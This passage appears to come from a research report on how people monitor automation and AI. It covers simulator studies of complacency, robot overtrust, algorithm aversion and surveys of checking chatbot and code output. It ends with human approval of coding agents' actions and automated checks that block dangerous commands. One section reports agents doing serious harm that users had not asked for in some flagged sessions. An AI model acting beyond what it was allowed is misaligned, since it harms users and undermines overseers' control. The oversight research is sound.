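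Conversely, a colleague who followed the program on exactly 40 of the 60 disagreements, but chose them at random, would have no reliance loss. She would still get only about 153 trays right on average, fewer than the program alone. Telling her about handwriting would help, but telling her to trust the program more or less would not help much.

Guo and colleagues found a case of this kind when they reanalysed earlier experiments. In a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues, people answered questions from a law school admission test with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. People and AI together did better than either alone, but adding explanations brought no further improvement, and Bansal and colleagues suspected over-reliance. The reanalysis showed that people did follow the AI somewhat too often, but that this reduced their performance very little. Most of the loss in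 performance came from following it on the wrong questions. In a 2019 study of hotel reviews by Lai and Tan, the AI was so much better than people that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little from their opinions, so the experiment could hardly have shown a benefit from working together.

A third reanalysis covers an experiment in which people predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. Those who made a prediction before seeing the AI's had a lower reliance loss than those who saw the AI's prediction from the start, but a slightly higher discrimination loss. This supports the worry that asking for first answers may make people look better calibrated than they are in ordinary use.

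To apply the framework, an analyst needs the correct answer in every case, the person's and the machine's separate answers, the person's final decision and the value of each outcome. The analyst also needs enough similar cases to estimate how often the machine is right on each kind. With free text, every case may be unique. If the analyst then treats each case as its own kind, the ideal decision-maker knows the outcome in advance and gets all 60 disagreements right. In the tray example, this raises the benchmark to 180, and the supervisor's reliance loss becomes 30% and her discrimination loss 40%. The main diagnosis changes from relying too little to picking the wrong cases, even though her decisions are the same.

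Guo and colleagues know that this method overstates what is achievable. They used it for their main results, but report that a more cautious method, which groups similar cases, led to the same conclusions. Their framework also assumes that the final decision is either the person's answer or the machine's. It doesn't cover people who settle on a figure between the two or rewrite half of a chatbot's draft.

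### When too little checking is complacency

Judging whether a person checks often enough also requires a standard. After an accident, investigators often find that an operator wasn't looking at the right instrument and call this complacency. Neville Moray, who had studied trust and self-confidence with Lee, and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected to this in 2000. *Complacency*, an article by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance, quotes their view that the word blames the operator for missing a signal when the fault may lie in the system's design. Moray and Inagaki proposed testing whether the operator looked less often than the best possible schedule requires. An operator with several things to watch can't look at all of them all the time, so even one who follows the best schedule will miss some signals.

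Suppose the supervisor does paperwork and glances now and then at a screen that shows whether the robot is moving. A glance takes 12 seconds. The robot gets stuck once in 250 minutes on average and stays stuck until she notices, and each minute it stands still wastes a minute of staff time. If she looks every *T* minutes, a stoppage lasts *T*/2 minutes on average. Her glances and the stoppages then cost the following amounts of time per hour:

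| She looks every | Glances | Stoppages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 2.4 minutes | 0.6 minutes | 3.0 minutes |
| 10 minutes | 1.2 minutes | 1.2 minutes | 2.4 minutes |
| 20 minutes | 0.6 minutes | 2.4 minutes | 3.0 minutes |
| 40 minutes | 0.3 minutes | 4.8 minutes | 5.1 minutes |

The best interval between glances is 10 minutes. In general it is √(2*cm*), where *c* is the time a glance takes and *m* is the average time between stoppages. Even on the best schedule, one stoppage in ten will last at least nine minutes before she notices it, so finding the robot stuck in a lift after nine minutes doesn't show that she checks too rarely. If she looks only every 40 minutes, she is checking too rarely, even in a week when the robot never gets stuck.

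The best interval also depends on the robot. If an update makes the robot get stuck only once in 1,000 minutes, she should check it every 20 minutes, so checking less often is not by itself evidence of complacency. And if the robot had become worse without her having any way to know, no one should blame her for choosing an interval that was right for the record she had seen.

*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* applies the same idea to earlier data from a flight simulation in which one of several tasks was automated. In its model, the best way to divide attention did not depend on how reliable the automation was. Participants with constantly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than the model's optimum, which could look like complacency. But they became more efficient over time, and growing complacency should have made them less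 efficient.

This test is difficult to apply because the best schedule is, according to the aviation safety site SKYbrary, very hard to define rigorously. In the example, it depends on the time between stoppages, the loss from a glance and the loss from a delay, and outside a simulator all three may be guesses. An error in any one of them has a limited effect, because the best interval changes only with the square root. If an investigator put the loss from a delay at twice its true value, the best interval would appear to be about 7 minutes instead of 10. An investigator can therefore still use the test to identify someone who looks only every 40 minutes, but can't fairly fault someone who looks every 12.

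Even when a person has clearly checked too little, calling it "complacency" doesn't explain why it happened. Aerossurance describes a proposal by Gemma Innes-Jones to ask instead whether the person failed to see the risk or saw it and accepted it. A supervisor who thinks the robot never gets stuck needs to see its record, while one who already knows the record may not mind the delays because they affect somebody else.

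### Questionnaires and behaviour

Many studies measure trust by giving people a questionnaire, which is much easier than reconstructing what they should have done. Schemmer and colleagues, for example, had participants rate four statements from 1 to 7, including "I think I can trust the AI" and "I trust the AI to keep my best interests in mind". Answers to the four statements agreed well with one another, but the scale measures a general attitude, combining opinions about competence and benevolence in one number.

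People with higher trust scores switched to the AI's answer more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong. The paper reports coefficients of 0.06 and −0.05 and calls them standardised, which would mean that trust hardly mattered. But the coefficients were statistically significant, and standardised coefficients that small wouldn't be with 199 people. They make more sense as changes of about 6 and 5 percentage points for each point on the trust scale, which would correspond to correlations of roughly 0.2. On either reading, the scale predicted how readily people switched to the AI's answer, but not how well they chose when to switch.

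*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a stronger link, a correlation of 0.425 between how much people said they relied on an AI system and how often they followed its recommendations. That leaves about 82% of the variation in following advice unexplained. Self-reported reliance had a weaker correlation, 0.26, with using the AI's explanations. People who used the underlying evidence more reported less reliance, as one would expect if consulting the evidence is a way of checking.

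Meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, have focused more on what influences trust than on its effects. The best-known meta-analysis of trust in robots, by Hancock and colleagues in 2011, found that trust was most closely associated with the robot's performance. It combined studies of what influences trust, so it can't show how well a trust score predicts reliance or checking.

Trust scores may predict reliance only loosely, because reliance also depends on self-confidence, workload and stakes. They also can't be compared directly with a program's accuracy, so there is no way to tell whether 5.5 out of 7 is too much trust in a program that is right 80% of the time. Researchers could instead ask a person how many of the program's next 20 answers she expects to be right, and compare her reply with 16, which is 80% of 20. A reply of 16 would show that her overall expectation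 was accurate, but she might still accept the program's answers on handwritten labels, where it usually fails.

Other kinds of self-report can be misleading too. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews studies of people using language models that sometimes give false information. In one, people choosing a car enjoyed using a language model more than ordinary search, even when the model led them to less accurate decisions. In another, explanations made answers seem better, and people asked fewer follow-up questions and relied more on wrong answers. Blanchard and colleagues conclude that neither satisfaction nor confidence can be used to measure appropriate reliance.

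Blanchard and colleagues also criticise the behavioural measures. Nearly every study they reviewed measured whether people relied on an answer, but far fewer measured whether people had doubted it or tried to verify it. They want researchers to record these steps separately, and to distinguish trying to verify an answer from succeeding. If the supervisor never looked at the labels on the 24 trays where she accepted a wrong answer, she may need to check more often. If she looked at 20 of them and misread the handwriting, more checks of the same kind would achieve little, and clearer labels would help more.

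Language models make this kind of record easier to keep because software can log which sources a user opened, what she copied and what she changed. They also make it harder because a user can accept only part of an answer. She might, for example, delete the one false statement in a long answer and copy the nine true ones. Whoever keeps the record then has to determine which statements are true and calculate the rates in the first table by statement rather than by answer.

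## How people monitor reliable automation and robots

If the models are right, people will check a machine less the longer it performs well, and more when checking is easy or an undetected error would be serious. Since the early 1990s, psychologists have tested parts of this prediction in simulators, where they can make a reliable machine fail at a chosen moment and see who notices the failure.

### Missed failures in a flight simulator

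*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports an experiment in which 40 people completed four 30-minute sessions of a simple flight simulation. Participants kept the aircraft on course and managed its fuel by hand, while an automatic routine watched for malfunctions. They were also supposed to catch any malfunctions the routine missed. The routine's reliability was constantly high or constantly low for some participants, and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others.

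After about 20 minutes, people monitoring an automated routine with constant reliability were much worse at catching its failures than people monitoring one whose reliability kept changing. But when monitoring was their only task, people caught failures very efficiently, and it made no difference whether the reliability was constant.

The cost threshold explains the second result well. Glancing at the instruments takes attention away from steering and managing fuel, so checking has almost no cost when a person doesn't have those jobs to do.

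The first result is harder to explain this way. If people responded only to the average error rate, those with the changing routine should have done better than those with the constantly good one and worse than those with the constantly bad one. Instead, they did better than the two constant groups taken together. Perhaps people keep assessing how good the machine is when its reliability changes, but stop when it stays the same because they expect to learn nothing new. The beta model of trust can't represent this because it assumes that the machine's ability is constant. The experiment counted missed failures rather than glances, so it can't show whether people looked too rarely.

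Later research confirmed the importance of workload. According to *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review, complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. It affects experts as well as beginners, and simple practice doesn't get rid of it.

### What operators look at before they agree

Psychologists in Berlin measured checking more directly, by recording which readings people opened before they accepted a machine's advice. Participants supervised a simulation of a spacecraft's life-support system. When something broke, an automated aid raised an alarm and named the cause. Participants could check this diagnosis by clicking on tank levels, flow rates and graphs, each of which stayed visible for ten seconds. They also had two smaller tasks to do at the same time.

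The aid could fail by raising no alarm when something was wrong, or by naming the wrong cause. A person makes an omission error by overlooking a fault that the machine didn't report, and a commission error by acting on the machine's wrong advice. Automation bias is the tendency to make both kinds of error.

Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, warned 24 engineering students that a diagnostic aid might fail. For half of them, the aid then failed to report two of the ten faults during training. In the 100-minute main session, the aid handled nine faults correctly before it missed one. Of the students who had only heard the warning, 80% overlooked this fault, compared with 18% of those who had experienced missed alarms in training. The second group had also looked at more readings in the quiet periods before faults than the first, about 19 a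 minute compared with 14.

When the aid missed another fault later in the session, 22% of the first group and 18% of the second overlooked it, so the difference had almost disappeared. The first group seems to have learned about as much from one failure during the session as the second had learned from the training. The groups had only about ten people each, so the percentages are imprecise, but the difference at the first missed alarm is unlikely to be due to chance.

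Experiencing missed alarms didn't make people check the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly. Both groups opened about 60% of the readings they needed to confirm a diagnosis. When the aid named a wrong cause at the end of the session, 74% of the students accepted it. These students had opened an average of 49% of the relevant readings during the first nine faults, compared with 89% for those who rejected the wrong diagnosis.

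An earlier experiment by the same group, which Bahner and colleagues describe, found the reverse. Students who saw wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but were no more watchful when the aid reported nothing. People therefore seem to keep separate expectations for each of a machine's functions. Muir and Moray reported in 1996 that distrust of one function spread to others, so the question isn't settled. If expectations are separate, a model with a single number for trust will wrongly predict what people do after a failure, because the failure will increase one kind of checking and leave the other unchanged.

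### A good record and one early failure

To compare the effects of success and failure, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010), in *Misuse of automation*, gave 88 engineering students the same kind of task. The aid made 5 correct diagnoses in a row for half of the students and 20 for the other half, and then named a wrong cause. Within each half, some students had also seen it make a wrong diagnosis at the very start. The table shows how many accepted the wrong diagnosis at the end:

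| | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| No failure at the start | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 |
| One failure at the start | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

An early failure reduced these errors from about 20% to 4.5%. The length of the good record had no detectable effect, although among students who hadn't seen a failure, fewer made the error after the longer record.

The students' checking didn't fall significantly over the two hours either, whether or not they had seen a failure. Across 20 correct diagnoses, those who had seen none opened 92.0% of the relevant readings, and those who had seen one opened 97.4%. By contrast, the trusting player in Han and colleagues' repeated game checks only a quarter of the time after three good rounds.

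This is evidence against the prediction that a good record quickly reduces checking, but the experiment made checking unusually attractive. The researchers told the students always to check the aid's diagnoses, opening a reading took one click, and every student had passed a test on finding faults by hand. Two hours may also be too short for checking to decline. Results can vary widely even within one laboratory; in the same group's earlier studies, the share of participants who accepted a wrong diagnosis ranged from 20% to 75%.

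Trust ratings were closer to what the models predict. They rose as correct diagnoses accumulated and fell sharply after a failure. Reichenbach and colleagues estimate that it took about 20 correct diagnoses to make up for one early failure. With the starting values used earlier for the hospital supervisor, the beta model would match this estimate if a failure counted five times as much as a success. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, also found that failures had a stronger effect than good experience.

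The students who saw the early failure kept checking almost everything, even though their trust recovered. The trusting player in the repeated game does the same after catching a betrayal. The match is only partial, because the students had not relaxed their checking before the failure. Still, their behavior shows that people can report restored trust on a questionnaire while checking as if they had none.

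Records of checking can also be misleading. Of the 11 students who accepted the final wrong diagnosis, six had not opened all the readings they needed. The other five had, but four of them couldn't correctly report what they had seen, including three who said that a nitrogen flow was normal when it was much too low. In terms of the cost threshold, they had spent the effort to check but had almost no chance of finding the error.

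### Following a robot that had just got lost

A single failure had a lasting effect on the students in Berlin, but almost no effect on participants in an experiment with a robot in a smoke-filled building.

For the experiment in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, Robinette and colleagues (2016) told volunteers, most of them college students, to follow a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" to a meeting room. A hidden researcher steered the robot straight there for some volunteers, and for others steered it first into the wrong room, where it circled twice. While each volunteer was in the meeting room with the door closed, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off the fire alarm. When the volunteer came out, the robot was pointing to an exit at the back of the building. The door the volunteer had used to enter the building was in the other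 direction, marked with exit signs.

All 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot, including the half who had seen it get lost. The researchers then gave people stronger reasons not to follow it. For several of 16 more volunteers, the robot stopped on the way to the meeting room and an experimenter said it had broken down. In another variation, it made obvious errors during the emergency. According to Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?*, people questioned the robot only when it made these errors, and even then some followed it towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

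Wagner and colleagues report that, in total, 27 of the 29 people who had seen the robot fail either followed it or stood beside it. This count slightly overstates compliance, since people who stood beside the robot weren't following its directions. The main group that saw the robot get lost had only 13 people, so the result is compatible with up to about 20% of people refusing to follow such a robot.

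The team had expected most of these people to refuse, because participants in its online maze experiments had done so. If the robot guided them badly in the first maze, the share who chose it again fell by 50% when the story was an emergency, and by 30% when they were offered a bonus of up to $1 for getting out quickly. People in the emergency version were 15.1% less likely to follow the robot in the first place. This fits the prediction that people are more careful when more is at stake, though they stood to lose only a character on a screen. Some people in the bonus version kept using a robot they said they didn't trust, because they thought it was better than having no guide.

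The team also ran an online version with nearly the same story as the real experiment, in which a robot took a roundabout route to a meeting and an emergency followed. Online participants again became much less willing to follow the robot. Wagner and colleagues consider several possible reasons why the result differed in the real building. Most participants in the building had noticed the robot's earlier mistake but may have thought it irrelevant to an evacuation. Several said they assumed the smoke was part of the experiment or that they didn't feel in immediate danger. Stress can make people passive and ready to accept instructions. Many hadn't noticed the exit sign because they were looking at the robot.

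If participants didn't notice the sign, they didn't know they had another option, so by Wagner and Robinette's conditions they weren't deciding whether to trust the robot. Yet 81% said afterwards that following it meant they had trusted it. To separate these explanations, researchers could have someone point out both exits before the alarm, so that anyone who then followed the robot would be turning down an alternative they knew about.

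Later research by some of the same people suggests that a robot can also overcome people's doubts by explaining itself. Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, simulated an emergency in which the robot directed people one way while a crowd of animated characters went another. People were more likely to follow the robot if it explained its directions.

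Researchers can't put volunteers in real danger, so it is difficult to study how people respond to rare, severe losses. One of the few relevant field experiments, which Wagner and colleagues describe, placed a robot outside the locked door of a student dormitory, where it asked passers-by to let it in. Fifteen people identified it as a possible bomb threat, and 13 of them let it in anyway. Their behaviour fits poorly with the idea that people weigh the size of a loss by its probability, because turning the robot away would have taken no effort, so even a very small chance of a bomb should have stopped them. However, they may have mentioned the bomb only when asked about it later, or they may have found it awkward to refuse.

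### Dropping an algorithm that has erred

People can also be too quick to give up on a machine. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, studied people who had to choose between a statistical algorithm and a human forecaster. People were especially reluctant to use the algorithm after seeing it make forecasts, even when it did better than the human. They lost confidence in the algorithm faster than in the human when both made the same mistake.

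A sharp reaction to one error can be reasonable, as it was for the supervisor who judged competence and benevolence separately. Software also tends to repeat its mistakes in the same circumstances, while a person's mistake may be a one-off. But neither reason justifies dropping an algorithm that has a better record than the human. Suppose an algorithm has been right 90 times in 100 and a human forecaster 80 times. One more error lowers the algorithm's record from 90% to 89.1%. Someone who switches to the human because of that error should expect about nine more wrong forecasts in every hundred.

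The problem also occurs outside the laboratory. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, a follow-up to this research, cites a 2003 survey of 240 firms, many of which didn't use algorithms for forecasting. Those that did made fewer forecasting errors, though they may also have been better run in other ways.

MIT's *How we really judge AI* contrasts the 2015 paper with a widely noted one from 2019, in which people preferred advice from AI to advice from humans. To reconcile such findings, *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) combined the results of 163 studies comparing people's preferences for AI and for humans. People tended to prefer AI when they thought it was more capable than a human and didn't think the task needed to be tailored to the individual. If either condition was missing, they preferred the human. For example, patients often want a doctor to check their skin for cancer even when an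 AI is more accurate, because they think the decision should reflect their own circumstances.

People have no general dislike of algorithms, which considerably revises the original claim. The first condition is consistent with the models, in which reliance depends on competence. The cost threshold doesn't include the second condition unless the payoffs include the wish to be treated as an individual.

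### Why people do both

The experiments on complacency and on algorithm aversion asked people to make different decisions, so their results are compatible even though they seem to describe opposite kinds of people. The students in Berlin decided whether to check an aid they were going to use anyway, while Dietvorst's participants decided whether to use the algorithm or a human. Someone can be reluctant to hand a task to a machine and still check its work too little once she has done so.

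The two situations also differ in how visible errors are. Even the best available algorithm almost never predicts next month's sales exactly, so anyone who compares its forecast with the outcome sees an error nearly every time. When a monitoring routine misses a malfunction, the person finds out only if she happens to look. People may therefore react strongly to the errors they see in both situations, but see far more of them in forecasts.

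Workload has a similar effect. A person doing three tasks at once notices fewer of a machine's errors and has more reason to leave it unchecked, while Dietvorst's participants could give the forecasts their full attention.

Dietvorst and colleagues found in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* that people are also more willing to rely on an algorithm they have seen make mistakes if they have some influence over the result. In the Berlin experiments, the student always made the final diagnosis, which may have made it easier to accept an imperfect aid. But control over the result doesn't explain the fire experiment, where people could only walk away from the robot.

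A robot's physical presence may partly explain why people followed the unreliable guide in a real corridor but abandoned it on a screen, although the smoke and the alarm differed too. The meta-analysis found that people are more favourable to AI with a body, such as a restaurant robot, than to an algorithm without one, according to MIT Sloan. In an experiment that Wagner and colleagues cite, people threw books in the bin when a robot in the room told them to, but not when it gave the same instruction over a video link.

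Efforts to reduce algorithm aversion risk making people less likely to check poor algorithms. In *Interaction Context is Key*, a meta-analysis of such efforts, Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe (2025) consider it promising to tell people how many others have found an algorithm useful. That should help when the algorithm is better, but in Biswas's simulation, the same kind of social influence almost stopped users from checking a poor AI. A company that measures its success by how many people accept the algorithm's answers won't notice whether they are relying on a good algorithm or a poor one.

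### Supervising a car that steers itself

Many cars can now steer and keep their distance from the car in front, but the driver must still watch the road and be ready to take over. The system performs steadily and the driver has other things she would like to do, which is the combination of conditions in which people did worst in the flight simulator. If the system makes a mistake, she may have only seconds to react.

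Suppose the system makes a dangerous mistake once in 1,000 hours, and a driver uses it for 300 hours a year. About three in four drivers will get through a year without the system making a dangerous mistake. If a driver looks at her phone and glances up every 10 seconds, and a mistake leaves her 4 seconds to react, she will catch 40% of the mistakes. On average, she can drive like this for more than five years before a mistake causes a crash.

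Until then, she concludes from experience that looking away is safe. Reichenbach and colleagues describe this as a loop in which people put less effort into checking, nothing bad happens, and they put in even less. The cost threshold leads to a different conclusion. Watching the road all the time would prevent 0.6 crashes per 1,000 hours. If an hour with her phone is worth $10 to her, looking away is the better choice only if she values the loss from a crash at less than about $17,000, and hardly anyone would value it that low if the crash could kill them.

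The driver also can't use the kind of schedule that suited the hospital supervisor, who lost only a little time if she looked late. A driver who looks up a few seconds late may crash, so occasional glances protect her only if the gaps between them are shorter than the time she has to react.

A driver may keep relying on an automated system even after seeing it fail. In March 2018, a Tesla using the company's Autopilot system steered into a motorway barrier in Mountain View, California, and the driver died. He had told his family that the car had steered towards the same barrier on earlier trips. The US National Transportation Safety Board concluded in 2020 that he hadn't reacted, probably because a game on his phone distracted him and he relied too much on Autopilot. A single crash can't show how common such reliance is, because investigators don't study the drivers who saw a similar mistake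 and became more careful. His case resembles the fire experiment more than the one in Berlin, where a single failure kept students alert for two hours.

The Board also found that the car did not monitor its driver effectively. To check whether he was paying attention, the car measured the force of his hands on the steering wheel, and it reminded him if it detected none. In the inspection game, the car was the inspector and the driver was the player being inspected. The car checked often but was unlikely to detect inattention, since a driver can rest a hand on the wheel while reading a message. A camera that tracks the driver's eyes would be a better check, but it would still miss some inattention. A person can look straight at a hazard without taking it in, just as four of the students in Berlin looked at the readings they had opened without taking them in.

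## How people check AI assistants and agents

Unlike the students in Berlin, most people who use a chatbot have had no training in finding its errors, and nobody tells them when to check. For *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed a representative sample of 1,503 people in the US in May 2025. About 63% used generative AI at least rarely. Of all respondents, 70% said it makes mistakes at least sometimes, and only 2% said it never does. Users and non-users gave similar answers.

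### What people say about their checking

In response to an open question about whether, why and how they checked the AI's results, 75% of the 890 people who gave a usable answer said they checked at least sometimes, including 13% who said they always did. Their reasons fit the cost threshold well. People checked because they had seen the AI make mistakes, because they were responsible for the result, or because an error would embarrass them at work. Others didn't check because the task was unimportant or they trusted the AI. One wrote, "I'm using AI to be quick and that's an extra step". Some had checked at first and stopped as they came to trust it, much like a player using the threshold strategy.

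Only 25% described comparing the answer with another source, such as a search engine or the links the AI provided. Another 11% said they checked when something looked suspicious or contradicted what they already knew. Kelley and colleagues point out that people who wait for a suspicious answer may never check a wrong one that looks plausible.

The 75% figure may overstate how much people check. The question followed others about the AI's mistakes, which may have made checking seem like the responsible answer. A person who looks up one answer in fifty can also truthfully say that she checks. In the experiment with the warm chatbot, about 32% of people never opened an ordinary website to check. That is not far from the 24% of survey respondents who said they rarely or never checked, but people may be more careful when answering test questions for researchers than they are at home.

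For *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025), Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues surveyed 319 knowledge workers about their use of AI. Workers who were more confident in the AI reported less critical thinking, while those more confident in their own ability at the task reported more. The cost threshold predicts the first result, since a more reliable AI needs less checking. The second may arise because people who know a subject find errors more easily, so their checks are worth more. Both results rely on workers' own accounts of how hard they thought.

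Checking is also harder in some places than in others. In the survey of 411 AI users in Kenya and Nigeria, Oyemike and colleagues treat verification as work that users have to do because the AI doesn't suit their circumstances. Of the 385 whose difficulties they could classify, 43.1% had problems such as slow connections or expensive mobile data. These problems make it harder to look things up, but the survey found little or no link between them and checking. People with more kinds of difficulty consulted slightly more sources (a correlation of 0.147).

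### When an organisation stands behind the answer

A customer who asks an airline's chatbot about refunds may assume the airline has made sure the answers are right. Blanchard and colleagues found few direct studies of how people treat such advisers. Most of the 18 studies in their table come from related settings, such as medical questions and quizzes. Blanchard and colleagues sort the evidence by whether people doubted an answer (scepticism), checked it (verification) or let it affect their decision (reliance).

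Scepticism doesn't necessarily reduce reliance. In an experiment by Spearing and colleagues, a warning about AI as a source lowered people's general trust in it, but specific false statements from the AI influenced them as much as before. Kıyak and colleagues showed medical students the standard warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes, and found no detectable difference in how often they took its diagnostic advice. That experiment measured only reliance, so we can't tell whether the warning failed to raise doubts or the students had doubts but didn't act on them.

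Helping people verify an AI's answers seems to work better. When Cabrera and colleagues told people what kinds of cases an AI tended to get wrong, they became better at detecting its errors in three tasks. Links to sources also reduced reliance on wrong answers, probably because they make an answer easier to check. In recordings of 77 people working with a language model that sometimes gave false information, those who relied on it too much often copied whole paragraphs without first reading the task properly, and they accepted some false statements even after hesitating over them.

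People can also do badly with an adviser that is usually right. Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 members of the public medical scenarios and let some of them consult a language model. The models alone identified relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases, but people using them did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than people using their usual resources. Over-reliance can't explain most of this gap, since people who passed on a model's correct answers would have scored well. Participants may have left out symptoms when describing the case to the model, or ignored its good suggestions.

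The organisation's backing also affects how much a customer can lose. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, even though its website had the correct information elsewhere. If companies have to pay for such errors, customers have less reason to check the chatbot's answers and companies have more. Lawyers who file an AI's invented citations don't have this protection, because courts punish them for it. Looking up a citation takes little time, so the cost threshold implies that lawyers should check even if invented citations are rare. Yet one database listed 1,434 legal cases involving AI hallucinations by May 2026. That count can't measure how common the problem is, because it leaves out filings in which someone checked and removed the false material.

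### How researchers check code

Code gives its user an easy check that text doesn't, since she can run it and see what happens. In the 2025 survey of researchers who use AI to write code, O'Brien and colleagues counted the checks that people described. Many described more than one:

| Check | Share of accounts | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Running the code | 52.8% | Wrong results that cause no error message |
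| Looking at the output | 22.5% | Wrong results that look plausible |
| Reading the code | 19.4% | Errors the reader doesn't understand |
| Looking at a graph | 16.2% | Errors in the data behind the graph |
| Comparing with a known result | 7.5% | Errors in cases the comparison doesn't cover |
| Automated tests | 2.8% | Errors that no test covers |
| Asking the AI to explain the code | 2.8% | Mistakes the AI repeats in its explanation |
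| Asking a colleague | 2.0% | Errors the colleague also overlooks |

Whether a check gives false assurance depends on the task. Suppose a researcher asks for code that combines two lists of patients, and the code drops everyone whose name has an accent. It will run without an error, and the combined list will look normal. If she had asked only for thicker lines on a graph, looking at the graph would be enough. The researchers who were fixing a bug were the most likely to rely on running the code alone (31 of 88 accounts). Running the code can show that the error message is gone, but the AI may have removed it by changing something that mattered.

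O'Brien and colleagues suggest asking whether a check uses evidence from outside the exchange with the AI, such as a hand calculation or a published result. Asking the AI to explain its own code doesn't provide such evidence. An outside check can be quick. One researcher made two small data files with obvious right answers and ran the code on them.

Experience made little difference to which checks people reported, but it affected their confidence. Researchers with less than about four years of programming experience tended to trust the AI more than themselves, while those with more tended to trust themselves more. The counts are probably too low for some checks, because a person who wrote "I ran it" may also have looked at the results. But people may also exaggerate how diligent they are.

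### Approving agents' code

An AI agent can write a whole change to a program and submit it for approval. On GitHub, a site where programmers share code, this is called a pull request, and the site keeps a public record of the reviews. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) used these records to follow 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from agents, 11,429 reviews in all over about seven months.

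Reviewers approved 30.1% of the agents' proposals in the earlier part of their records and 36.8% in the later part. About half of the reviewers became more approving, and 28% became less so. Their comments on the code fell from an average of 1.01 per review in the first tenth of reviews to 0.79 in the last. The typical time between a proposal and its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, but most of that was probably waiting time. Approval of code written by people fell in the same projects, so reviewers hadn't simply become more lenient.

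Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely explanation. They argue that people who had good reason to trust the agents more would approve more often but inspect the code as thoroughly as before. But the cost threshold implies that someone who expects fewer errors should spend less effort looking for them. Comments are also a poor measure of effort, because a careful reviewer who finds fewer problems will write fewer comments and approve more often even if she reads every line.

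Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the agents may also have improved. They tried to separate the effect of a reviewer's experience from that of the date and found that experience mattered more, but the two are hard to tell apart because a person's later reviews always have later dates. To find out whether the extra approvals were mistakes, researchers would need to know how many of the approved changes later caused bugs. They would also have to count the changes that projects accepted without review, since people who stop reviewing leave no reviews to analyse.

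### Approving agents' actions

Agents can do damage before anyone reviews their code. Claude Code, a coding agent made by Anthropic, edits files and runs commands on the user's computer. It originally asked for approval before each action by default, but users could let it act without asking.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares users with different amounts of experience. New users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its work steps compared with about 5% for new users. Anthropic's explanation is that new users approve each step and so have little need to interrupt,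 while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

Experienced users therefore seem to check less, and in a different way. The difference matters because an interruption comes after the agent has started. Stopping an agent halfway through writing a bad function avoids most of the trouble, but only a check beforehand can prevent the loss when an agent is about to delete the only copy of a file.

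The records only partly fit the threshold strategy, in which a player cuts her checking all at once. The share of sessions without approvals rises much more gradually, but this could still happen if each user switched suddenly and users switched at very different times. A bigger difference is that the player's later checks are random, while a user interrupts when something catches her attention, so an agent that did harm quietly would be less likely to be checked.

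Experience may not explain the whole increase, because people who stay for 750 sessions may have trusted the agent more from the start. The study, as reprinted in The Greek Courier (2026), also notes that some users may just be changing a default setting to suit their preferences. A better comparison with the threshold strategy would follow individual users after the agent made a serious mistake, to see whether they went back to approving every action and for how long.

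### What an approval shows

In *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic's engineers describe "approval fatigue", in which people who have to approve many actions stop paying close attention to them. The company later published figures on this in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which announced that an automated check would replace most requests for approval. Users approved 97% of requests for individual actions but rejected 39% of the plans the agent showed them before starting work. A quarter of interactive sessions began with approval requests turned off.

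Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate as a sign that many users approve without looking. The rate alone can't show this, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of commands if one in a thousand were dangerous. Rejected plans are also hard to interpret, since a user may reject a safe plan because she wants something else. The company's log records users' choices but not whether those choices were right.

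In an experiment, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work with an AI agent, and once replaced one of the agent's requests for approval with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, including all but six of the 143 that testers refused. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

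These testers had less reason to be careful than most users, because a mistake in the test environment could not damage their own projects. But they knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful. The fall from 17% to 5% compares different people, since each tester saw only one dangerous command. If quick clickers were more likely than careful readers to reach 50 requests, some of the fall would be due to who was left rather than to fatigue. Anthropic was also promoting the automated check, so an independent replication would be valuable. Still, 13.6% is so low that many of the testers can't have been reading the commands carefully.

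Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. A language model judged that the agent had done serious harm the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. This comparison comes closer to measuring whether approvals were right, but it doesn't account for how often sessions were flagged. If the systems flagged 1% of manual sessions and 4% of automated ones, serious harm would be more common with the automated check, at about 10 sessions in 10,000 compared with 6.

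### Longer tasks

Agents now work longer without a person's involvement. According to Anthropic, the longest 0.1% of Claude Code's uninterrupted stretches of work lasted more than about 25 minutes in late September 2025 and more than 45 minutes by early January 2026.

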